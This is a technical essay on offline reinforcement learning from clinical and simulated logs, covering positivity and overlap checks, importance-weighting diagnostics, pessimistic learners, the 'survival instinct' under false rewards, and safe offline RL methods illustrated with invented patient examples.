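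Overlap can disappear long before that. Suppose half of all patients receive a drug, and their records list yes-or-no signs that are independent of one another within the treated and untreated groups. Each sign appears in 60 percent of treated patients and 40 percent of untreated ones. With one sign, the propensity is either 0.6 or 0.4. With six, a patient who has all of them has a propensity of 0.92. With 47, about 70 percent of patients have a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9, although no single sign strongly predicts treatment.

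D'Amour and colleagues turn this into a bound. By Bayes' theorem, strict overlap limits how much more common any combination of measurements can be among treated patients than among untreated ones. If half of the patients receive treatment and η = 0.1, no combination can be more than nine times as common in one group as in the other. This limit applies to all p variables taken together, so the more variables there are, the less the two groups can differ on each. Averaged over the variables, the difference between the group means is at most

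(1/√p) · √‖Σ‖ · √B, with B = 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 when half receive treatment

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables within one of the groups, and ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue, the variance along the direction in which patients differ most. The bound holds for each group's matrix, so the smaller ‖Σ‖ sets the limit. For independent variables with a standard deviation of 1, ‖Σ‖ is 1, and a floor of 0.1 gives a limit of 2.67/√p. The groups can then differ by at most 0.71 standard deviations on average with 14 variables, 0.39 with 47, and 0.08 with 1,000. The invented signs differ by 0.41 standard deviations, so 47 of them exceed the limit. The bound is loose, since the floor of 0.1 had already failed with six signs.

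Correlated variables are less of a problem. If all the measurements reflect a single underlying severity, ‖Σ‖ grows in step with p and the bound does not tighten. Overlap also remains if clinicians respond to only a few of the recorded variables, because the others add nothing to the prediction of treatment. However, the analyst must then believe that exchangeability holds given those few variables alone. Variables that predict the treatment but have no bearing on the outcome are better left out, since they reduce overlap without removing any confounding.

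For a pessimistic learner, each added measurement spreads the same records over more kinds of patient and raises b.

### Thirteen decisions in a row

The problem is worse when decisions come in sequences. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the learned policy had to choose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, 25 possible combinations in all. The average patient had 13 such decisions. The reward came only at the end and was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

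To estimate how a new policy π would have done, analysts often reweight the patients in the log. The weight of a patient with actions a₁, a₂, … in states s₁, s₂, … is

w = [ π(a₁|s₁) / π_D(a₁|s₁) ] × [ π(a₂|s₂) / π_D(a₂|s₂) ] × …

*Importance weighting* gives more weight to patients whom clinicians treated much as π would have, and less to the rest. If π always chooses the same action in a given state, a patient's weight drops to zero the first time a clinician chooses a different one.

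Suppose each of the 19,275 patients in the log had 13 decisions, and clinicians matched the new policy half the time, independently at each step. Then only about 2 patients (19,275 × 0.5¹³) would match it throughout. At 80 percent agreement, about 1,060 would, or 5.5 percent of the log. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, an average of just 25 of the 3,855 test patients matched the learned policy throughout. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167. The 25 patients were also atypical. They averaged 3.7 decisions instead of 13, because a shorter stay leaves fewer chances to disagree.

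Algorithms that learn Q can use far more of the log. At 50 percent agreement, about 125,000 of the 250,000 individual decisions match the new policy, and a Q-learner can join one patient's first day to another patient's second day. Joining days across patients is valid only if the Markov assumption holds. Complete matches don't need the assumption for this purpose because each comes from a single patient, but they still require exchangeability.

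The learned policies in the study also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the log contains poor outcomes with treatment and almost no outcomes without it. The algorithm therefore favored the option with almost no data, a failure that pessimism directly addresses.

Checking overlap would not have helped with the intubation problem that Gottesman and colleagues found. When their algorithm could decide only whether to intubate, it chose intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were also available. The problem was that the list of actions was too short, and there may have been plenty of data on each action.

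Gottesman and colleagues also tested how much a learned policy depends on how the state is encoded. They sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy, then repeated the clustering from four different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters agreement fell to 14 percent. (Picking at random among 25 actions would give 4 percent.) Overlap checks also depend on the encoding, because propensities and counts do. A cluster may contain 50 treated and 50 untreated patients and look well covered, even though all the treated patients have low blood pressure and none of the untreated ones do.

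Evaluating the policies was just as difficult. Gottesman and colleagues compared several estimates of value, using 750 clusters and 50 random splits of the data. The basic importance-weighted estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to 100 by many orders of magnitude. Estimates from a learned model of the patients were steadier but implausible. The clinicians' policy, under which 21 percent of patients died, had a value of about 30, and a value of 50 would already mean that no patients died. Some of the model's estimates reached 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

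Two estimators that rescale the weights gave plausible values but led to different conclusions. The one that also used the model suggested that the learned policy was better than the clinicians. With the other, this advantage disappeared, and the best policy appeared to be never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who match that policy are those to whom clinicians gave neither, because they were not very ill.

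Gottesman and colleagues found a similar flaw in a popular informal check. Researchers plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, they take this as evidence for the policy. But a random policy and a policy of no treatment gave much the same U-shaped curve, because sicker patients receive larger doses and the study's dose bands put most recommendations close to zero on the plot's scale.

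### What the diagnostics measure

An analyst with one yes-or-no treatment and two or three grouped variables can tabulate the records and look for empty cells. With more variables, analysts usually estimate each patient's propensity and draw separate histograms for treated and untreated patients. Positivity is in doubt at propensities where only one histogram contains patients.

Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, automate this check. They divide the propensity scale into 100 bins, find those with patients from only one group and test whether chance could explain the other group's absence, correcting for the number of tests. They deliberately designed the method to detect structural violations and left thinly covered regions to the later estimation step, so finding no violations does not mean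 that there are enough data.

A histogram of propensity scores also depends on the model used to estimate them. Suppose that men with a certain diagnosis always receive a drug and women with the same diagnosis never do. If the model has no interaction term for sex and diagnosis, it may give both groups a score of 0.5, and the histogram will show overlap where there is none. A more flexible model would separate the groups, but with many variables it can also overfit, making positivity appear violated when it is not.

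After finding a gap, an analyst needs to identify the patients in it. Decision trees can help because they split the records by simple rules, such as "older than 70 and lactate above 4". Wolf and colleagues train a tree to separate the patients in suspicious bins from the others, then translate its branches into sentences. They tested it on a software company's marketing emails by deleting from the emailed group everyone with a profile between 1,500 and 1,800 days old and fewer than 50 days since the last email, and the tree recovered that rule. Ring and Schomaker describe another algorithm, PoRT, which uses regression trees to search for subgroups where a treatment is rare, and an extension, sPoRT, for sequences of decisions. All these searches need thresholds, which can cause them to miss small groups of unusual patients. For example, the tree of Wolf and colleagues discards any branch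 that holds less than 1 percent of the violating records.

Ring and Schomaker's own diagnostic is more like an uncertainty penalty. For each patient, it measures how much of the log lies near the combination of state and treatment that the new policy would produce. It works for doses as well as yes-or-no treatments and does not depend on a particular estimation method. The analyst still has to decide how near a record must be to count and how many such records are enough.

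Importance weights give a more direct picture of how much evidence there is for one particular policy. The *effective sample size* is commonly calculated as

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 99 patients have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, all 100 have non-zero weights, but n_eff is only about 4. Gottesman and colleagues counted every patient with a non-zero weight, so their figure of 25 is, if anything, too high. They advise researchers to always look at the distribution of the weights. They also suggest evaluating policies that spread their probability over several reasonable actions, which leaves fewer patients with a weight of zero and gives clinicians a choice.

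The effective sample size has a blind spot. Only logged actions have weights, so a treatment that nobody ever gave cannot produce a large one. Sachdeva and colleagues found a simple check for this. If the logging probabilities are correct, then on average over many logs

mean weight + share of π's choices that have no support = 1

A mean weight of 0.7 suggests that the new policy would choose actions outside the support 30 percent of the time. The check is noisy when some actions are rare. If the least likely supported action has probability 0.01, the formal bound of Sachdeva and colleagues requires about seven million records to estimate that share to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, although the estimate converged in their simulations. In a clinical log, the analyst must also estimate the logging probabilities, and errors in those estimates also shift the mean.

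Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, instead use a parametric bootstrap to test the whole estimation procedure. The analyst fits a model to the data, generates artificial datasets from it and applies the chosen estimator to each. Because the true answer under the model is known, the analyst can see any systematic error. Ring and Schomaker caution that the result is optimistic, also reflects other kinds of sparsity, and applies only to the estimator tested. It can serve as a warning, but it doesn't show what to change. Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, stresses that estimators differ greatly in how well they withstand poor positivity, and that bias can grow without any increase in variance. Narrow error bars therefore don't prove that overlap is good.

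### When the log contains no alternatives

Sachdeva and colleagues study what happens if nobody checks overlap in *contextual bandits*, problems with a single decision per case, such as a website choosing which product to show. The data contain no records of an unsupported action, so the action adds nothing to the importance-weighted estimate, which in effect gives it a reward of zero.

Scoring untried treatments as 0 can be cautious or reckless, depending on how the designer codes the outcomes. Suppose a death counts as −1 and survival as 0. Policy A uses only recorded treatments, and 10 percent of its patients die. Policy B gives 70 percent of patients an untried treatment that would kill them all, and gives the rest a recorded treatment that is perfectly safe. A scores −0.1 and B scores 0, so the learner chooses B, however many records it has. If survival instead counts as 1 and death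 as 0, A scores 0.9 and B only 0.3. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss is at least the full range of the rewards times the largest unsupported share of any policy under consideration, so a single poorly supported candidate is enough to make the worst-case loss large.

Some logs contain no variation. Large recommender systems often show a user the same ranking whenever the same situation recurs, because random rankings would be inefficient and risky. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items and therefore six possible rankings. The old system always shows one of them, and the new policy would show that one only 10 percent of the time. The log has no records of the rankings the new policy would show the other 90 percent of the time, so ordinary importance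 weighting greatly underestimates the policy's value.

Their solution relies on users' clicks varying even when the ranking does not. If a user clicks a certain item 20 percent of the time under the old system and would click it 48 percent of the time under the new policy, the method weights each reward that followed a click on that item by 0.48/0.20 = 2.4. The resulting estimate is unbiased if two conditions hold. Every item that users might click under the new policy must have some chance of a click under the old one, and what users do after clicking must not depend on the other items on the page. In practice, a model must also supply the click probabilities. The method had lower error than existing ones in simulations and on real data, but it cannot estimate rewards from an item that the old system never displayed, since nobody could click it.

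Tamano instead looks for variation in decisions given the patient's earlier state. A rule may forbid a drug in the current hour even though, given the patient's state some hours earlier, either decision was still possible. The method computes its weights from that earlier state. It also needs a reward model whose errors, for a given earlier state and action, do not vary with the current state. This is hard to believe when the rule exists because the drug acts differently on patients in the state where it is forbidden. Unless the model captures that difference, the method applies results from patients for whom the drug was safe to patients for whom it was forbidden.

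### Whom the answer then describes

Petersen and colleagues regard every response to a positivity violation as a trade, in which the analyst gives up part of the original question for one that the data can answer. The invented log of 1,000 patients can show how these trades differ. Suppose that clinicians had given the drug to all 500 severely ill patients, of whom 250 died. Among the 500 mildly ill patients, 10 percent of the treated and 20 percent of the untreated died, as before. The log now has no records of severely ill patients without the drug.

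| Response | Result | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | The drug lowers deaths by 10 points | Mildly ill patients only |
| Restricting the policy | 30% die if everyone gets the drug, 35% if only the severely ill do | All patients, but only for policies that treat every severe case |
| Extrapolating | 40% would die if nobody got the drug | All patients, if the drug helps severe and mild cases equally |
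| Bounding | Between 10% and 60% would die if nobody got the drug | All patients, with no assumption about untreated severe cases |

*Trimming* means dropping the patients for whom overlap is poor. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) derived a rule for choosing whom to drop. Dropping patients shrinks the sample, which raises the variance, but dropping those with extreme propensities also removes the least reliable comparisons. If outcomes vary equally in all groups, the best rule keeps patients with propensities between α and 1 − α, where α depends only on how the propensities are distributed. Keeping patients with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 came within 4 percent of the lowest possible variance in all the distributions they tried. Because the rule does not use the outcomes, an analyst cannot choose whom to drop to get a preferred result. The work was later published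 as *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009).

In a well-known dataset on job training, the trimming method of Crump and colleagues kept 312 of 2,675 people and cut the variance by a factor of 160,000. The gain is so large because most of the comparison group was so unlike the trainees that an average effect for everybody was essentially impossible to estimate. Crump and colleagues acknowledge that the trimmed estimate describes a group chosen for statistical reasons. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) object that this group may not be the one policymakers care about. In medicine, trimming keeps the patients clinicians disagreed about treating and drops those they nearly always treated, who are often the sickest. A hospital that learns its policy from a trimmed log still needs another rule for patients like those dropped.

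Trimming also works badly with many variables. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if some model predicts treatment with a given accuracy, the share of patients with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − accuracy)/η. At 97 percent accuracy and η = 0.1, an analyst who trims to that range must discard at least 70 percent of the patients.

Restricting the policy keeps all the patients but narrows what it can recommend for them, as pessimism does. Sachdeva and colleagues compared a strict version, which bans every unsupported action, with a looser one that caps the share of unsupported choices at κ. Their tests used labelled images, where the action is to guess the label, and credit card transactions, with progressively more deficient logs. The ban did poorly, probably because it often excluded the best action. The cap did well throughout, and they recommend it. Methods that filled the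 gaps with a regression model also did well at first, but their accuracy fell when the model had fewer input features. A wrong label in these tests did little harm, though, whereas in a hospital a κ of 0.05 would allow up to one decision in twenty to have no precedent among similar patients.

A softer restriction is to shift current practice instead of replacing it. Ring and Schomaker discuss policies that change each patient's actual dose by some amount, and a proposal by Kennedy to change the odds of treatment. Doubling the odds turns a propensity of 0.2 into 0.33, but a propensity of zero stays at zero, so the new policy never includes an action that clinicians would not have taken, and no positivity assumption is necessary. But the resulting estimate may not answer doctors' question, such as which patients should get the drug.

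Extrapolation and bounds both keep the original question. Extrapolation is correct in the example only because the example was constructed so that the drug helps everyone equally, which nothing in the log could confirm. The bounds do not depend on this assumption, so they cannot show whether withholding the drug from everyone is better or worse than giving it to everyone. A pessimistic learner that assumes the worst for untreated severe cases uses the upper figure of 60 percent and gives the drug, which is the right choice here. Hidden confounding would widen the bounds further because even the recorded averages would be in doubt.

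Petersen and colleagues also list adjusting for fewer variables as a response, but it is easy to misuse. If the analyst removes severity from the altered log, the empty cell disappears because patients are no longer grouped by severity. Overlap then looks better, but severity confounds the comparison again.

### Recorded variables and retained records

The original log of 1,000 patients, without its severity column, passes all these checks. Every patient has a propensity of 0.45, which is between 0.1 and 0.9. For the policy of never giving the drug, each of the 550 untreated patients has a weight of 1.8, the mean weight is exactly 1, and the effective sample size is 550. A tree finds no uncovered subgroup because it has no variable to split on. None of these checks reveals that the policy would lead to more deaths than giving everyone the drug.

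The checks can fail to detect missing records just as easily. Suppose the log does include severity, but the hospital has lost the files of 30 of the 60 severely ill patients who died without the drug. Seventy untreated severe cases remain, of whom 30 died. The propensity among the severely ill is now 85 percent, still within the usual limits, and no cell is empty. But mortality appears to be 43 percent without the drug and 50 percent with it, so the drug looks harmful even though it saves one severely ill patient in ten.

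## When the logged behaviour was itself unsafe

A log can be complete, well covered and free of hidden confounders, and still record mostly bad practice. Pessimism holds a learner to that practice as firmly as it would to good practice. Staying within the data's support is safe only if the data have some further property. The clearest account of that property began when Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with false ones and found that offline algorithms still learned competent and safe policies in many cases.

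### Good policies from false rewards

One test used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as it can without falling. Li and colleagues kept the logged movements but set every reward to zero, to a random number between 0 and 1, or to the negative of its true value. The true reward includes a point for every step the robot stays upright, so the negated reward subtracts a point for each of those steps. In one log, from a partly trained policy, runs lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. When the researchers trained ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, on that log with negated rewards, the resulting policy kept the robot upright for 998 steps, compared with 808 when they used the true rewards.

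They explain the effect with a small grid world where an agent earns 1 for touching a key and loses 1 for touching lava. In the log, runs that touched lava stopped at once, other runs continued to the time limit, and an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pure imitation failed on these data. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, solved the problem with all three false rewards and produced the same policy each time. The algorithm gives the lowest possible value to anything past the end of a record, so it avoids moves that led to short runs, and the shortest runs in this log were the ones that ended in lava.

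### A constraint that nobody wrote

Li and colleagues call this tendency the *survival instinct*. Let c_μ(s,a) equal 1 if a state-action pair lies outside the support and 0 if it lies inside, and let r̃ stand for whatever rewards the log contains, right or wrong. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r̃(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E_π[ Σ_t γ^t c_μ(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ 0

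Since c_μ is never negative, the constraint rules out any policy that ever leaves the support. A pessimistic algorithm doesn't impose this constraint explicitly, but it has to do well under every reward function that agrees with the log where there are records, including functions that are very low everywhere else. One of those functions is r̃ minus a large penalty for leaving the support, and a policy can do well under it only by staying within the support. The proof covers several published algorithms, including MOPO, but not CQL.

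To be "sufficiently pessimistic", a learner may have to score decisions outside the log far below any logged reward. With logged rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the general theorem can require scores of around −1,000 for those decisions.

The constraint applies to the whole sequence of events. Suppose a log contains a common action after which supervisors usually stepped in and ended the recording. An imitator takes that action because it is common, and then reaches a situation the log doesn't cover. A pessimistic learner avoids the action if the log covers some other course of action to the end.

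Li and colleagues derive a safety corollary from this result. If the data cover only safe states and some safe policy stays within the support of the data, then with high probability the learned policy visits only safe states. They consider both premises mild, and point out that the people who gathered the data need not have behaved safely, because an analyst can delete the unsafe states afterwards.

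The guarantee also limits only a discounted average of the probability of having left the support by each step, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a policy certain to leave the support at step 298 would still satisfy a limit of 5 percent.

### Positive data bias

To get from support to good performance, Li and colleagues need a property of the dataset that they call *positive data bias*. Take a class of possible reward functions r̃, which may all be wrong, and consider every policy π that solves the constrained problem above to within δ for one of them. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if each of these policies satisfies

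V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

where r is the true reward, π* is the best policy and O(δ) is a term that shrinks in proportion to δ. In other words, a learner can pursue any of the wrong rewards and still end up within about ε of the best result, provided that it stays inside the log. If ε is zero, the bias is infinite and the rewards in the log hardly matter.

A log produced by an optimal policy has infinite positive bias, because the only way to stay in its support is to act optimally. Interventions can also create positive bias, since it is sufficient that no logged action is much worse than the best action available in the same state. This condition holds if supervisors always step in before a serious mistake, even if the people they supervise are far from expert.

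Rare mistakes can destroy the bias. An imitator can learn very well from an expert who makes a grave error once in a thousand decisions, because it will copy the other 999. But the error is in the data's support, so a learner with a wrong reward may seek it out. A larger and more varied log contains more such errors, which is why Li and colleagues question the common advice to make data as exploratory as possible. They also caution that the bias can conflict with what the user wants.

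### Where the effect held and where it failed

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Fifteen of their datasets come from three simulated robots, and the logs differ in who produced them: an untrained policy, a partly trained ("medium") one, an expert, a mixture of medium and expert, or a policy in training, with everything recorded until it reached the medium level ("medium-replay"). On the scoring scale, a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. These are some of the results for ATAC:

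| Robot and log | Average in the log | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Walker, medium | 62 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

The hopper's and walker's runs end when they fall, so the longer runs in their medium logs are generally also the better ones. Every run of the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, lasts 1,000 steps however badly it runs, so the length of a run doesn't indicate its quality. Half-cheetah policies trained with false rewards did worse than the average run in the mixed log.

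The replay logs contain many different ways of staying upright, and an algorithm needs the reward to identify the good ones. PSPI, another provably pessimistic algorithm, learned safe but low-scoring policies from the hopper's replay log when the rewards were zero or negated. These policies stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps in every test but scored only 31 or 32, compared with 101 for the true rewards.

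The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL scored 81 on the walker's medium log with the true rewards and between 1 and 15 with the false ones.

Another fifteen datasets come from tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. In the original simulator every run lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such data generally have no positive bias. They changed the simulator to end each run at success, and marked success as a state in which the robot could remain forever. ATAC and PSPI with false rewards then generally roughly matched or beat imitation. On the peg task, imitation succeeded 58 percent of the time and ATAC with negated rewards 92 percent.

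The set-up limits what these results imply for a hospital. Before training on the false rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the hopper or walker fell. If they had kept the falls, a policy could have stayed near the data by falling over. ATAC was also trained with the true rewards on a log from an untrained hopper, whose runs lasted 22 steps on average. It stayed upright for 79 steps when the falls were in the data and for 567 when they were not. The algorithms received no safety labels, but someone had already identified the falls and removed them.

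The researchers also chose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and kind of reward. They ran candidate policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score, a method that can't be used with patients.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) provide some independent support for the basic observation. They also obtained good policies from zero and random rewards on the same family of robot datasets, using other algorithms. Li and colleagues learned of this work after submitting their paper. Shin and colleagues suspected that offline learning on expert data amounts to imitation, but imitation cannot explain the results on the medium logs.

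### Measuring the bias

Li and colleagues propose to estimate the bias of a dataset by training on wrong rewards on purpose. Let Ĵ* be an estimate of the best achievable return, and let J_zero, J_random and J_negated be the true returns of policies learned from the three false rewards. The score is

Ĵ* / max( Ĵ* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0 )

With ATAC, the hopper's medium log scores about 12 and the half-cheetah's mixed log scores 1.7, if the expert's 100 is taken as the best return. A score of 1 means the worst of the three policies earned nothing.

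The score is useful for judging benchmarks. If an algorithm does just as well without the rewards, the benchmark is a poor test of its ability to maximise them. The score is less reliable as a property of the data alone, because it depends on the algorithm. On the walker's medium log, it is 3.7 for ATAC and 1.01 for CQL. Calculating it also requires the true return of each policy, so somebody has to run the policies or evaluate them some other way. The score measures return, which may not include every harm.

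Analysts without a simulator can still use part of the idea by retraining with all rewards set to zero and comparing the resulting recommendations with those of the original policy. If few recommendations change, the original policy depends almost entirely on which decisions the log contains rather than on their outcomes.

### Removing the costly steps

Li and colleagues tested the safety corollary on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated point or car incurs a cost whenever it does something unsafe. They deleted every step with a cost, ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, and compared the results with those of specialised methods that used the full data and the cost labels. They counted a policy as safe if its total cost was no more than about 34.

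ATAC met the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialised method for each task met it on 7, so simple deletion was competitive. But on the four "circle" tasks, both algorithms had costs between 2.4 and 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that a safe policy is hard to learn from these datasets, since most of the specialised methods also did poorly on them.

Later results on the same benchmark cast some doubt on that explanation. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a simple baseline that imitates only the complete runs whose total cost met the limit. Under a stricter limit of 10, this baseline was safe on three of the four circle tasks, so the logs for those three tasks contain enough safe behaviour to learn from.

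Whether single steps or whole runs were deleted may explain the difference. Deleting only the unsafe steps leaves the steps that led up to each violation in the log. In theory, a pessimistic learner avoids those earlier steps because the log lacks data on what came immediately after them, but a neural network may fill a small gap with values from the steps on either side. Deleting whole runs also removes the steps that led up to the violation. Either kind of deletion can erase the evidence that an action is harmful.

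### Harm that is common and unpunished

Most real logs contain unsafe states that nobody has deleted. In an invented log of 10,000 agitated patients, clinicians gave 9,000 a high dose of a sedative and 1,000 a low dose. The reward measures how calm a patient is over the next hour, and averages 0.80 for the high dose and 0.75 for the low dose. Serious breathing problems follow 6 percent of high doses and 1 percent of low doses, but the reward does not include them.

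With b equal to one divided by the square root of the number of records, the lower estimates are 0.79 and 0.72. The learner chooses the high dose, and the penalty widens that dose's lead from 0.05 to 0.07. Overlap is adequate, and more data would not change the choice, because the estimates already measure accurately how well each dose calms patients.

Including the harm in the reward helps only if its weight is large enough. If each breathing problem subtracts 1 point, both doses average 0.74, and the penalty then favours the high dose because clinicians used it more often. If each problem subtracts 2 points, the low dose scores higher even after the penalty.

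A learner with a strong survival instinct can be harder to correct, because its policy depends less on the reward. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning may reproduce racial or gender biases in its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward will not easily remove them.

### States without a safe precedent

The corollary's other premise fails when the log contains no safe way to proceed from some state. Suppose a small hospital gave every patient with a ruptured aorta fluids or drugs and never transferred any to a surgical centre, although surgery would have saved many. A pessimistic learner can only pick the less deadly of the recorded treatments, and b stays small because both are well documented. A list of actions that omits the right response has the same effect, as with the intubation policy of Gottesman and colleagues.

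Deleting the unsafe outcomes first does not solve the problem. If nearly all of these patients died, the state almost disappears from the log and every action in it becomes unsupported. The penalties are then about equally large, so the choice depends on how the model extrapolates from other kinds of patient. Designers can detect this situation because every action in the state has a large b, and the system can then leave the decision to a clinician.

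The survival instinct helps if an earlier decision can keep patients out of the dangerous state, because the learner will avoid the path that leads there. It can't help patients who already have the rupture when they arrive at the hospital.

### Safe responses that are rare

Even when the log contains the safe response, the penalty may keep the learner from choosing it. In another invented log, patients had low blood pressure and signs of internal bleeding. Nearly all received fluids, while a few went straight to surgery.

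| Response | Patients | Survived | b, in points | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 2,500 | 60% | 2 | 58% |
| Surgery | 16 | 81% | 25 | 56% |

The learner recommends fluids. If the observed survival rates are the true ones, about 21 more of every 100 future patients will die than if it had recommended surgery. This is consistent with the theorem of Jin and colleagues, which limits the loss to twice the penalty on the best action, or 50 points here. If the log were about 1.6 times as large, with the same proportions and survival rates, it would include 25 surgical patients. The penalty on surgery would then fall to 20 points, and the learner would recommend surgery instead.

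Sixteen records of a reckless experiment would receive the same penalty as sixteen records of a life-saving operation. With so few patients, a high survival rate could well be luck. But being cautious about an estimate doesn't necessarily protect the patient, and here it leads to the more dangerous treatment.

More data can overcome the penalty on a rare response only if that penalty depends on the number of records. CQL's penalty depends on an action's *share* of the log. For a policy that always operates on these patients, the penalty is α(157 − 1), or 156α, in a log of any size with the same proportions. Surgery can then rank first only if the designer lowers α as the log grows.

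### Telling the learner what counts as harm

*Safe offline reinforcement learning* drops the premise that the log covers only safe states. It gives each logged decision a cost c(s,a) as well as a reward, and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit κ. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a series of ordinary offline problems by putting a price λ on harm. They train on the modified reward

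r − λ[ c − (1 − γ)κ ]

and then raise the price if the resulting policy is too costly, or lower it if there is room to spare. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 10, the allowance is 0.1 per step, so a harmless step gains 0.1λ and a step with a cost of 1 loses 0.9λ. In the practical version the algorithm chooses among a few fixed prices, and even two were enough for good results.

The proof assumes that some policy meets the safety limit, and its error term depends on how well the log covers the best policy at each penalty on harm. Labelling harm therefore makes it possible to learn from a log that contains it, but doesn't make up for missing examples of safe behaviour. If the log contains no transfers to surgeons, the method can't learn that a transfer is the right choice, however heavily it penalises death.

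Labels alone also do not make an algorithm safe. Hu and colleagues point out that keeping a policy close to the data can undermine a safety limit when the data include unsafe runs, while discarding those runs loses some of the most rewarding behaviour. Their method, QPT, uses a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent history, a target reward and a cost budget. Separate value functions for reward and cost guide its training. When the policy runs, it generates several candidate actions, drops those whose predicted cost exceeds the budget and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward.

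They compared methods on 38 simulated tasks. Each cell below gives the average reward, followed by the average cost as a multiple of the limit:

| Method | Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8) | MetaDrive, driving (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Imitating safe runs only | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.13 |
| CDT, a similar sequence model without value functions | 0.51 / 2.73 | 0.61 / 0.95 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
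| BCQ-Lag | 0.40 / 6.70 | 0.60 / 1.54 | 0.29 / 0.64 |

BCQ-Lag combines the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, which keeps actions close to those in the log, with a penalty for harm. On Safety Gymnasium it still reached almost seven times the safety limit. Imitating safe runs met the limit on 37 of the 38 tasks, and QPT met it on all of them. Simple imitation of well-chosen runs is a strong choice for a designer who cares mainly about safety, though in the driving tasks it earned only about half of QPT's reward.

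QPT's record needs some qualification. On three tasks its reward was negative, meaning it fell below the lowest return used to set the scale. Hu and colleagues also picked each method's best configuration by its results in the simulator. To limit overestimation, their training formula uses the lower of two value estimates for both reward and cost. This is pessimistic for reward but optimistic for cost, so a designer who wanted caution about harm would use the higher cost estimate.

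Step-by-step cost labels are often unavailable. It may be easier to collect a few complete examples of unacceptable behaviour, such as drives in which somebody ran a red light. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, combine a small set of such *non-preferred trajectories* with a large set of effective runs of unknown safety, and use neither rewards nor costs. They train a model to give each decision a cost between 0 and 1, so that the total C for a non-preferred run τ_N tends to exceed the total for an ordinary run τ_U. The assumed probability that τ_N is the worse of the two is

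exp(C(τ_N)) / [ exp(C(τ_N)) + exp(C(τ_U)) ]

and training makes this as high as possible. The policy then imitates the ordinary runs, subject to a limit on its predicted total cost. In tasks with speed limits and navigation hazards, this produced policies nearly 2.8 times safer than the best competing method, without a loss of reward.

The approach learns by comparing ordinary runs with non-preferred ones, so the ordinary runs must be safer on average. If nine in ten clinicians already use the dangerous dose of the sedative, a handful of "bad" cases with the same dose will look much like the rest. If a hospital selected the bad cases by outcome, it would gather many patients who were very ill from the start, and the model might learn to assign a high cost to severe illness. The learned cost also has no natural units, so a limit on it does not translate directly into a number of injuries.

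Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, keep the idea of staying near the data but make the safety of the data an explicit requirement. They note that standard offline methods neither exclude unsafe states from their datasets nor guarantee that the learned policy stays in a safe region. Their method starts from a behaviour policy π_b that is assumed to remain within a known safe set, either because engineers designed it as a controller or because they trained it on data without unsafe steps. For discrete actions, the learned policy is

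π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a) / τ )

where a larger τ keeps it closer to π_b. An action that π_b never takes gets a probability of zero. Lim and colleagues admit that a policy fitted to safe data may still stray outside the safe set when somebody runs it.

This rule also strongly disfavours rare responses. In the bleeding example, with survival as the value, it makes surgery more likely than fluids only if τ is below about 0.04. Favouring common actions is reasonable if engineers have checked that they are safe, but an unchecked log provides no such justification.

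### "The safety of the data manifold"

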